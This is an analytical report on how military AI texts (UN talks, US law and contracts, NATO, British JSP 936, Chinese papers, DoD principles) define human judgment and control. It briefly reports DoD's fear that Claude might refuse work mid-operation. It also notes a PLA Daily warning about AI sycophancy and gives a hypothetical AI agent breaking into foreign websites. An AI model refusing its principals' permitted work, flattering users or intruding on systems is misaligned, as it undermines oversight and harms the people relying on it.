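The convention dates from 1980. Its 128 states parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new text. In 2025 its expert group discussed drafts that called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This phrase combines language from both camps, and what it requires depends on the context. Before the review conference of 16–20 November 2026, the experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it would be legally binding.

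Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. By the middle of the conference, 98 states supported one, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The proposal failed. Its opponents included the United States, Russia and Israel, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters.

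Early on 21 November, the conference agreed on a compromise that gives a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", though the secretary-general had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) also reports that the ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate binding law. The ICRC noted that 163 states had backed a call to negotiate an instrument in the UN General Assembly's First Committee in October. That number may be larger than 98 because a state can support "an instrument" without accepting that it must be binding.

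In the two years of work, negotiators have to settle how precise the text will be as well as whether it is binding. A binding protocol that required only "context-appropriate" judgment would give a trainer no more guidance than the American directive does. The ICRC's proposed ban on systems that directly target people would be far easier to apply, even as a nonbinding political pledge, because a reviewer could ask what kind of target the weapon was designed to attack. Neither would govern a planning tool like the brigade's, because the talks concern weapons that select and engage targets.

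### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

In the United States, Congress could turn the standard into law through the annual defence authorization bill, which sets policy for DoD. As Liang reported, the Senate committee's version would extend the duty on human judgment from the weapon's design to the conduct of personnel, but it would still not specify how much judgment is required. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The headline of O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, indicates the limits of this approach, because "ultimate responsibility" identifies who answers for a strike but not what that person must check beforehand.

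The bill has no final text. In July, the House narrowly passed its version, and Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version in protest over the Iran war. The Senate still had not advanced its version when Congress adjourned at the end of September. In mid-November, Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the bill together with defence spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Negotiators could still drop or rewrite the AI provisions.

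Even a clear statute might not change practice quickly. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* describes an administration that has rejected or refused to follow parts of the previous year's defence act, and argues that Congress would have to enforce its requirements through funding and oversight. A testable duty is easier to enforce this way, because a committee can ask DoD for the training records or approval logs and see whether they exist.

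### Anthropic's contractual limits

The sharpest dispute so far over a fixed rule concerned a contract. In autumn 2025, DoD and the AI company Anthropic discussed putting the company's language model, Claude, on GenAI.mil. DoD wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every DoD contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision.

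In *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that today's frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. It presented its limits on both uses as based on its knowledge of how its models fail, and acknowledged that DoD makes military decisions.

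DoD objected to a company setting limits beyond the law. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over the department. Emil Michael, DoD's chief technology officer, said Anthropic had indicated that DoD would have to call the company in real time to seek an exception to one of its limits. That would be a serious problem in combat, and the thirteenth target poses the same problem for an hourly limit. DoD also denied wanting the uses in question. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes its spokesman as saying that it did not want to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". So the two sides disagreed less about that use than about who could prohibit it and how fixed the prohibition should be.

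When Anthropic refused to yield by a 27 February deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth then designated it a supply chain risk. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and lacked an adequate basis for calling it a risk. In September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld an exclusion under a different, broader statute. The majority held that the government had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

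The appeals court accepted that DoD could reasonably fear Claude might refuse to work during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists the government's evidence, which included a claim that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms of use. In the California order's account of what may be the same episode, an executive asked a contractor a question for unclear reasons, and Amodei had told DoD that Anthropic had no objection. Neither ruling decided whether the two limits were wise. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

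The limits were only partly testable as rules. A ban on lethal autonomous warfare is firmer than a requirement for "appropriate" human judgment, but Anthropic could not enforce the ban technically or see how DoD used the model, so it could not check compliance. The ban also would not have covered the 20-second approval. Amodei's statement describes fully autonomous weapons as ones that take humans out of the loop entirely, and an officer who approves a recommended target, however hastily, is still in the loop.

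OpenAI accepted different wording. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* quotes a clause under which DoD will not use the system to direct autonomous weapons independently "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI says it can verify compliance by running its own classifiers (programs that flag forbidden uses), a check that Anthropic lacked. But the prohibition applies only where a law, regulation, or Department policy already requires human control, and Directive 3000.09 permits weapons that select and engage targets on their own.

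Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, ask whether the clause fixes the law as it stood at signing. The contract's testing requirement for AI in weapons cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, but the prohibition refers to "Department policy" without a date. On a plain reading, DoD could therefore narrow or widen the prohibition by changing its own policy, without renegotiating the contract.

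## The human role in NATO, British and multilateral principles

NATO's 32 members write their own weapons policies and own nearly all of the alliance's forces, so NATO cannot order a British or Polish officer to check an AI tool in a particular way, but it can get its members to agree on common wording. In 2021, with its first AI strategy, NATO adopted six Principles of Responsible Use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The principles apply to every type of AI application so, unlike DoD Directive 3000.09, they cover planning tools like the brigade's in the bridge case.

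### The human role in NATO's principles

Under the principle of responsibility and accountability, NATO and its members commit to developing and using AI "with appropriate levels of judgment and care". The phrase closely follows the first of DoD's ethical principles, but leaves out that principle's statement that DoD personnel must exercise the judgment, and names nobody in their place. In ordinary usage, judgment would mean deciding whether an output is good enough to act on, and care would mean doing the checks that decision needs. The principle uses the word "human" only for responsibility, adding that "clear human responsibility shall apply". A headquarters could meet that requirement by recording who answers for a plan, even if that person never looked at the AI output it relied on.

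Governability means that people can keep a system within its intended functions. It requires that people and systems interact in an "appropriate" way, that people can spot and prevent unintended effects, and that they can disengage or switch off a system that misbehaves. Engineers have to build these abilities, and operators have to recognise when to use them. An examiner can test both by introducing a fault and timing how long a crew takes to notice it and shut the system down. This test suits a Phalanx gun but is little use for the bridge plan, because the brigade's tool did not malfunction when it used a week-old report.

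The explainability principle is more relevant to the planner's problem. It requires AI applications to be "appropriately understandable and transparent", including through review methods, sources and procedures. The planner has little use for an account of the model's inner workings but needs to trace the figure of 36 hours to the report behind it. The brigade's tool allows this with one click, so it arguably complies, but the principle does not require anyone to check the report. Full explanations may also be impossible. In the presentation *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO*, alliance adviser Nguyen (2024) lists the "black box" nature of AI among the main challenges and notes that it affects decision-makers' trust.

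The reliability principle is the most specific. Each application must have "explicit, well-defined use cases", and NATO or its members must test it for those uses. A program that recognises tanks in aerial photographs fits this requirement easily. A general-purpose language model doesn't, because staff can use it for tasks as different as summarising a report and planning an attack.

### NATO's review board and certification standard

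NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024, partly in response to such models. The public summary describes them as multi-purpose and calls it vital to use them as soon as possible where applicable. It keeps the six principles but does not explain how to define a use case for a tool with so many uses. The full strategy may go further, but Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) noted at the time that NATO had not released it and that the summary contained few details. The revision also set new goals for carrying out the principles, including assessment templates, review processes and a network of test centres that can judge whether an application is safe to use.

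The Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, which NATO set up in 2022 and to which each member nominates one expert, does much of this work. Under its published terms of reference, the board produces toolkits, develops a certification standard and shares good practice. Within NATO, project leaders periodically assess their own adherence to the principles, and NATO bodies must comply with the certification standard "once issued", but member states can choose whether to use the toolkits. The terms also require the board not to raise unnecessary barriers to adopting AI quickly.

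The board began work on the standard on 7 February 2023, and NATO (2023) expected to finish it by the end of that year. In November 2024 the British defence ministry said the board was still developing it, and it is unclear whether NATO has issued it since. The board planned a process standard, which would certify how a team develops and manages a system, so a project could pass without anyone measuring whether its users catch bad outputs.

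Nikos Loutas, who heads NATO's data and AI policy, argues that the board keeps the principles from being merely theoretical, according to the Philippine News Agency's *NATO's AI strategy focuses on responsible use*. The self-assessments partly support his claim, because a project leader has to complete them in writing. But that same leader judges whether the project complies.

The principles place no direct duty on developers, but governments can write them into contracts and investors can make them a condition of funding. The NATO Innovation Fund, which invests in young technology companies, includes the principles as an appendix to its responsible investment strategy (NIF 2026). A start-up may therefore encounter them before it sells anything to an armed force.

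### Britain's named officers

Britain already has a more detailed system than NATO's. The UK Ministry of Defence's policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) has five ethical principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Human-centricity requires the ministry to assess a system's good and bad effects on people. Human control comes instead under responsibility, which requires clearly defined means for people to exercise it. For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, the policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement".

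Within three months, a member of the House of Lords asked what guidance officers would have on what this phrase allows. Baroness Goldie replied for the ministry that officials were still exploring how to carry out the policy (Parallel Parliament, *Autonomous Weapons*, 2022).

The UK Ministry of Defence gave the fullest public answer in November 2024 with Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. JSP 936 covers software that helps to develop courses of action, which would include a British brigade's planning tool. It exempts common office tools only when the material they produce carries little risk, so a tool used to write an attack plan would not be exempt. It defines "must" as marking a compulsory requirement and "should" as marking recommended practice.

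Several of the compulsory clauses turn the principle of responsibility into a job for a particular person or board:

- The executive board of each major defence organisation, such as the Army, must give the ministry's second permanent secretary a yearly statement of AI ethical assurance, backed by evidence that others can audit.
- Each of these organisations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must ensure that assurance is in place for every AI project under that officer's authority.
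- The official in charge of a medium- or high-risk project must inform that officer about it.
- When a system passes from one organisation to another, for example from developers to operators, the receiving senior officer must understand and accept the risk of using it.
- When Britain uses foreign AI, the senior officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy.

An inspector can check most of these duties by asking for a name, a statement or a record of acceptance. The organisations have nominated their officers, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025). Every AI use also needs a risk rating, which determines who may approve that use. Critical risks go to the second permanent secretary or, in exceptional cases, to ministers, while an organisation can approve minor ones itself.

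The duties are weaker closer to the person who reads the output. In the bridge case, staff must label the plan as a product of AI. From the label, the commander would learn that software had helped to write the plan, but not that the repair estimate was a week old. The ministry only recommends identifying other information sources and their origins when AI gives an operator "advice", and having a subject-matter expert check the output when AI supports important or risky decisions. The expert's check could have caught the old report, but a planner who skips it departs from good practice without breaking a compulsory requirement of JSP 936.

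Training has a similar gap. The ministry must train and supervise staff until they are sufficiently competent, but JSP 936 acknowledges that no set competency profiles existed for AI roles when it was published. The recommended training content is more specific. It covers a system's limitations, unusual cases and the point at which a team must fall back on other ways of working, so that users can judge how much to trust the system.

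JSP 936 describes itself as an "aiming point or ideal end state" in many respects. It says organisations that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply. *Supporting Resources*, part of a set of discussion cards for defence project teams, says the second part of JSP 936 contains a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, which is not available to the public. Some of the detail missing from the public guidance may therefore exist inside the ministry.

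Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow also independently compared the directive's requirements with the practical work of assurance and found eight problem areas, including the adequacy of evidence and the interaction between people and AI, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* (2026). Teams must monitor a system's performance "at an appropriate rate", but CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* finds that this requirement has not yet led to concrete contract terms. A supplier could deliver a model that passes its tests and then grows less accurate in use, with no contractual duty to report the change.

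### Reports that Britain may let AI select targets

At the end of May 2026, the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reported that British officials were considering giving weapons more freedom to choose targets. Al Carns, speaking as armed forces minister, said it should be possible to remove the human from the process when necessary, because Britain's adversaries would not accept the same limits. He also said this did not contradict official policy, according to in.gr's *Το αμφιλεγόμενο σχέδιο του βρετανικού στρατού για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek account of the interview.

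The 2022 policy gives Carns's point some support, because it does not require humans always to choose targets, although Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) described the idea as lifting such a requirement. The policy requires human involvement that fits the context, and a commander who sets the area, time limit and type of target before launch could count as involved. JSP 936 allows the same flexibility. The ministry will not list acceptable and unacceptable systems because it holds that compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does.

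A less certain claim comes from MiGFlug's *The UK's Drones Won't Always Ask Permission to Fire* (2026), a commercial aviation blog post, which reports that the Defence Investment Plan of 30 June describes future weapons that would make targeting decisions without a person authorising each strike. Even if the post is right, the plan would not necessarily break the 2022 policy. After the UN review conference in November, the minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that human involvement remained necessary in weapons that detect, select and engage targets, according to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*. Britain appears to have kept its wording while some officials explore how much autonomy that wording permits.

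Decision aids may test the policy sooner. In January 2026 the ministry named 26 companies to work on decision-support software for Asgard, a programme meant to help the Army find and strike targets faster. In Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026), the campaign group Drone Wars UK dismisses the ministry's assurances about such systems as too vague to mean anything. That is a fair criticism of the term "context-appropriate", but it doesn't account for the named duties in JSP 936.

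Those duties would still not guarantee that someone checks how old the data is. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (War on the Rocks, 2026) calls for mandatory testing and cites an allegation that an American strike on a school during the Iran war relied on outdated data. An algorithm reportedly identified the target, and the people overseeing it missed the error.

### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

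The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued a revised text that November. The declaration is not legally binding. By late November 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, including Britain and most other NATO members but not China or Russia.

Under the declaration, states should train the people who use military AI, and those who approve its use, to understand its capabilities and limitations well enough to make "context-informed judgments" and reduce the risk of automation bias. In the bridge case, this would include the planner, and also the commander if the commander approved the tool's use. The declaration leaves each state to decide what counts as "sufficiently" understanding a system and how to test that understanding.

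The Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague the same month, with South Korea as co-host. About 60 states, including the United States and China, supported a call to action under which humans remain responsible for decisions made with AI. They also acknowledged that limited time and capacity can weaken human oversight.

In Seoul in September 2024, a similar number endorsed a more detailed Blueprint for Action, but China did not. Under the blueprint, relevant personnel should be able to adequately understand, explain, trace and trust the outputs of military AI. "Trust" is an odd inclusion, since a trained user should also be able to recognise an output that should not be trusted. At the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present endorsed the final document, and both the United States and China declined.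 The document included training for personnel who operate military AI.

States and other groups also held informal UN exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026, for which Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) proposed measures to protect civilians. These exchanges can cover decision aids, which the talks on autonomous weapons largely leave out.

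The table applies the five questions to the clause in each text that comes closest to what a user must do.

| Text | Who? | What act? | Which conditions? | What level? | What check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO, responsibility principle | NATO and its members | Develop and use AI with judgment and care | Any AI application | "Appropriate" | Self-assessment in NATO's own projects; voluntary for members |
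| UK Ministry of Defence, JSP 936 | A relevant subject-matter expert | Makes additional checks on the output (recommended) | AI supports an important or risky decision | None stated | None stated for this step |
| Political Declaration | Endorsing states | Train users and those who approve use | Any military AI capability | "Sufficiently" understand capabilities and limitations | None stated |
| REAIM, Seoul blueprint | "Relevant personnel" | Understand, explain, trace and trust outputs | Any military AI capability | "Adequately" | None stated |

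The British clause would be the easiest to turn into a testable duty. A headquarters could make the check compulsory, assign estimates about the enemy to an intelligence officer, and require that officer to record the date of each source before the plan goes to the commander.

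## The human role in Chinese military writing and diplomacy

China has not endorsed the Political Declaration or the later REAIM texts, but it has published its own positions on human control of military AI. Officers and scholars of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, have also written extensively about AI and command. Their newspaper articles and the foreign ministry's papers are not doctrine, though readers can easily mistake them for it.

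### What the different sources can show

Diplomatic papers show what the Chinese government is prepared to tell other states. They are official, but they are not orders to PLA officers.

Doctrine and academy textbooks are a better guide to what the PLA expects of its officers. The 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the PLA's National Defense University, treats machine intelligence and human-machine teamwork as ways to decide better than the enemy. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre, has translated it into English. A strategy textbook won't cover how a brigade planner should check a repair estimate. Doctrine might, but the PLA has not published the text of the joint operations outline it adopted on a trial basis in 2020.

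Articles in the military press and journals are far more common, and most argue for a view. Many appear in PLA Daily, the PLA's official newspaper. According to the translator's notes to *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, a January 2025 article, editors review the newspaper's contents for alignment with military and Party positions. Publication there shows that officers may hold the article's view in public, but it doesn't oblige them to act on it.

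### Control of weapons in the diplomatic papers

The *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls on all countries to keep weapon systems under human control and to try to ensure that people can suspend them at any time. It also calls on countries to hold humans ultimately responsible and to give operators "necessary training", but does not describe the training.

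China's arms-control white paper of November 2025, available on the Ministry of Foreign Affairs website, again demands human control in order to prevent "unauthorized actions". It also says that people rather than weapons should decide the outcome of a war, an idea Mao Zedong made famous in 1938.

These papers concern control rather than judgment, which is the subject of the American directive. In the bridge case, the brigade fully controls its artillery but could still attack based on a week-old report. The white paper mentions "AI-assisted systems" among the developments that worry other countries, but its demand for control covers only weapons.

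### The five features of an "unacceptable" weapon

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which it submitted to the UN talks, is more specific. In it, China proposes to ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon has five features:

1. Lethality: it carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill.
2. Autonomy: no human intervenes or exercises control during the entire task.
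3. Impossibility of termination: once it has started, nobody can stop it.
4. Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. Evolution: it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what humans expected.

*China's Position on Autonomous Weapons* records that China had used nearly the same list in 2018 to define lethal autonomous weapons. The *CCW Report*, an account of the 2022 talks by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, describes the features as a package, so a weapon must have all five. The table checks three real weapons against the list. Harpy, an Israeli drone that China has bought, circles over an area and dives on enemy radars.

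| Feature | Simple anti-personnel mine | Harpy, in a version without a recall link | Phalanx in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy | Yes, once laid | Yes, once launched | No, a crew supervises it |
| Impossibility of termination | Yes | Yes | No, the crew can switch it off |
| Indiscriminate killing | Yes, it kills whoever steps on it | No, it attacks radars | No, it fires at fast incoming objects |
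| Evolution | No | No | No |

The mine comes closest to having all five features on China's list, although it contains no computer. A weapon with all five would learn in the field, keep operating despite any command to stop, and kill whatever it found, including the troops who launched it. No army has an obvious reason to build such a weapon, and the law of war already forbids indiscriminate ones. China also wrote that the features "include but not limited to" these five. If a weapon must have every feature to be banned, adding a sixth would make the ban even narrower.

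Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous, but they must always remain under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. A Harpy that nobody can recall fails this condition but has only three of the five unacceptable features, so it fits neither class. The mine also fits neither class. China's two classes cover only the extremes and omit many of the weapons between them.

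The power to suspend a weapon is the easiest part of the Chinese position to test. A team could launch a drone, send the stop command at random moments and record how often and how quickly the command worked, first over a clear radio link and then under jamming. China sets no minimum success rate or maximum response time and leaves each country to decide on its own measures. Taken literally, the requirement that humans be able to suspend a weapon is stricter than anything in DoD Directive 3000.09, which allows autonomous weapons that no operator supervises.

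Other states have noticed the gaps. Canada questioned the stress on lethality, which could allow non-lethal autonomous weapons. China itself asked for more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution. In a working paper for the same UN convention, China (2025) restated its general principles without listing the five features. The omission may not mean much, because most of the paper is about landmines and the convention as a whole.

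The 2022 paper is also unclear about decision aids. China argues that autonomy outside the "killing chain", as in reconnaissance drones, raises no humanitarian concern. Two paragraphs later, it counts observation, orientation and decision as links in that chain. A tool that finds a vehicle in drone footage and recommends attacking it would raise no humanitarian concern under the first passage but would be part of the killing chain under the second.

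### Nuclear weapons and the talks with the United States

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024). Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary included the same point.

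The Lima statement clearly excludes a machine that launches nuclear weapons on its own, but not software that advises the person who launches them. If a program mistook a rocket test for an attack, and a leader with ten minutes to respond believed it and ordered a strike, a human would still have controlled the decision. Yuan (2026) reviews Chinese discussion of AI across the nuclear field, from command and communications to decision-making and autonomous nuclear weapons, whereas the statement deals only with the last step.

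Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Chinese foreign ministry said the dialogue would cover AI's risks and benefits, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. For the channel to work, each side has to know which incidents it must report. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country could be one such incident. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report these incidents to them.

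Human judgment became a topic in the talks in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced an agreement on military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes two different descriptions of the agreement from one interview with him. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence), and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

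The choice of wording could change which decisions the agreement covers. "Any military decisions" would cover the brigade's plan and every shot from a Phalanx. "Major military operation" might exclude both, as well as a strike on a single vehicle. Under either wording, even an officer who approved each target in 20 seconds would be "involved".

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the meeting contains the agreement. In the Chinese account, which Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) took from the state news agency Xinhua, Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machines unless governments define which decisions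 people must make. He also wants concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or prolong a war. Unlike the wording of the agreement, those scenarios could be used by instructors as exercises.

### Intelligentized warfare and weak commanders

PLA authors describe war as modernising in stages. "Mechanised" forces rely on engines and armour, "informationised" forces on networks and precise weapons, and "intelligentized" forces on AI throughout, from sensors to planning to weapons. PLA Daily has a regular column on intelligentized warfare, which had passed 70 instalments by April 2023. PLA authors mainly hope that AI in command will let a force understand a situation and act on it before its enemy can.

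Concern about its own officers' abilities gives the PLA another reason to want decision aids. It has not fought a major war since 1979, and for about a decade its own media have complained of the "five incapables", officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. Software that reads reports and drafts plans seems to offer such officers help with most of these tasks.

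But an officer who cannot judge a situation will struggle to judge an AI tool's description of it. If the brigade's planner doesn't know how army engineers repair a bridge, a repair estimate of 36 hours will seem as plausible as one of 12. The tool helps a weak staff produce plans faster, but a weak staff is also less likely to notice a bad plan.

Competition adds to the pressure. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, draws on 59 Chinese-language journal articles published between 2020 and 2022 by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics. Many of these writers saw AI as a chance to catch up with or overtake the American military, and many feared that the PLA was still behind.

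### The debate over who decides

PLA Daily usually says that machines calculate and humans decide. An article of 31 December 2024, reported by DT Next, described AI as "a tool guided by human judgment" that could help with data analysis, simulations and planning. The author argued that commanders can respond creatively to a changing battle, while AI works within limits set by its algorithms. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, finds that whenever the newspaper discusses AI and command, it gives the same assurance that the machine may sort data and draft options, but authority and responsibility stay with the commander. Lim doubts that the PLA can still keep this promise.

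Dividing the work this way is harder than it sounds. In the bridge case, the tool only drafted options, and the commander made the decision. But the tool also chose the estimate and left its date off the comparison page, so it had already determined much of what the commander could consider.

Other Chinese writers expect people to give up more control. In 2016 Chen Hanghui, of the PLA's Army Command College, predicted a battlefield "singularity", a point at which people can no longer keep up with the fighting and must leave most decisions to machines. In 2021 Wu Mingxi, a researcher in China's arms industry, described three stages. In the first, people lead and unmanned systems assist them. In the second, unmanned systems do most of the fighting under limited human control. In the third, people write the rules beforehand and machines act on them.

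Wu's final stage would need more precise guidance than PLA Daily's division of labour. An officer can follow an order to use good judgment, but a machine needs limits it can apply, such as an area, a time or a maximum age for a sighting. The people who write those limits would have to use their judgment before the battle, as a ship's captain does before switching a Phalanx to automatic.

Some of the most practical writing is about dependence on machines. South China Morning Post's *China's military warned against dangers of AI sycophancy* reports on a PLA Daily article about the tendency of AI models to agree with their users, even when the users are plainly wrong. Its author called this a "severe threat" and warned that it could damage the quality of command decisions. An instructor could easily build a drill on this in which two students give a model the same report, but one says the enemy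 will need 12 hours to repair the bridge and the other says 36. If the model agrees with both, the class will have learned not to treat its agreement as a check on their estimates.

The Communist Party's control of the PLA complicates the idea that "the commander" decides. A PLA commander shares leadership of the unit with a political commissar, and the unit's Party committee makes the major decisions. Someone still has to decide whether the commander, the commissar or the committee should question the repair estimate. Lim cites a 2025 PLA Daily article that made the related point that AI cannot resolve how to allocate command authority.

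AI might also appeal to leaders who distrust their officers. Nouwens, in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, discusses AI in command as a way to overcome possible disloyalty. She expects a higher risk of escalation if the PLA does this, because how the AI forms its decisions, and from what data, is poorly understood. Foreign scholars disagree about how much the Party's demands limit the PLA. Tirk (2026), in *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars*, describes a range of opinion that includes the view that the PLA's role as the last defence of Party rule holds it back as a fighting force. If that view is right, an officer may have good reason to follow the advice of an approved AI system, since rejecting it and being wrong could look like disobedience.

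### What an instructor could use

No publicly available Chinese text gives an instructor enough detail to grade an officer's judgment of an AI output. China's 2022 working paper comes closest, stating that people who develop or use acceptable autonomous weapons "must receive comprehensive and systematic training". It doesn't specify the tasks, the passing standard or the examiner. Because the clause applies to weapons, it may not cover a staff officer using a planning tool. The white paper's reference to "military ethics and security education" is vaguer.

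The PLA may well have better guidance that it does not publish. Its Outline of Military Training and Evaluation sets what units practise and how evaluators grade them, so it is the most likely place for a rule on checking AI outputs, but the full text is not public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a Chinese planner must check the date of an estimate, how often officers reject a tool's advice, or whether anyone tests them with false recommendations. The lack of published guidance is weak evidence that none exists, since Britain also withholds its toolkit for assessing ethical risk from the public.

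CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* finds that the PLA wants AI decision-support systems and recommends that the United States talk to China about using them responsibly. CSET thinks binding commitments are unlikely but that continued talks could produce minimum technical standards. A modest first standard would require every such system to show the date of each source beside its estimate. Both sides could agree to this without revealing war plans.

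## "Justified confidence" and "appropriate trust"

A planner who checks every figure a tool produces saves little time by using it, so at some point the planner has to trust it. DoD has issued a series of texts on "Responsible AI", its name for developing and using AI safely, lawfully and ethically. These texts describe the right amount of trust as "justified confidence" or "appropriate trust". Trainers can use these phrases only if they know who should have that trust and what evidence would support it.

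### Whose trust the texts seek

An advisory panel, the Defense Innovation Board, spent 15 months on the five ethical principles that DoD adopted in 2020, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*. The principles apply both in combat and outside it:

- Responsible: personnel exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care, and remain responsible for how they develop and use AI.
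- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology, including its data sources.
- Reliable: each AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests it for those uses throughout its life.
- Governable: the department designs AI so that it can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and so that a system that misbehaves can be switched off.

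None of the five principles mentions trust or confidence. Both words appear in the deputy secretary's memo of May 2021, Department of Defense (2021), which reaffirmed the principles and added six "foundational tenets" for carrying them out. Five of the tenets cover governance, acquisition, requirements, cooperation with outsiders, and the workforce. The other, "warfighter trust" (warfighters are DoD's fighting forces), calls for training and for a testing framework with real-time monitoring, user feedback and "algorithm confidence metrics" to ensure "trusted and trustworthy" AI. An algorithm's confidence is its own estimate of how likely its output is to be correct, and a user may have good reason to disagree with it. For example, the brigade's tool in the bridge case could show 90 percent confidence in its repair estimate without taking the age of the report into account.

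CSET's *A Common Language for Responsible AI* judged the five principles "not quite sufficient" to guide everything from development to operations. In June 2022, DoD issued more specific guidance, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which assigned tasks under each tenet. Under warfighter trust, it aims to make system operators familiar and proficient enough with the technology to have justified confidence in it. A month later, CDAO's fact sheet *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Test & Evaluation* (2022) promised "justified confidence" to "stakeholders" and said that monitoring systems after fielding could build "appropriate warfighter and public trust".

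The list of those meant to have this trust varies. The 2021 memo lists end-users, warfighters and the American public. FCW's *The Pentagon's plan for 'responsible AI'* (2022) reported that Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks added international partners when the Pathway came out. Neither list names commanders separately, although a commander may depend heavily on a tool without opening it.

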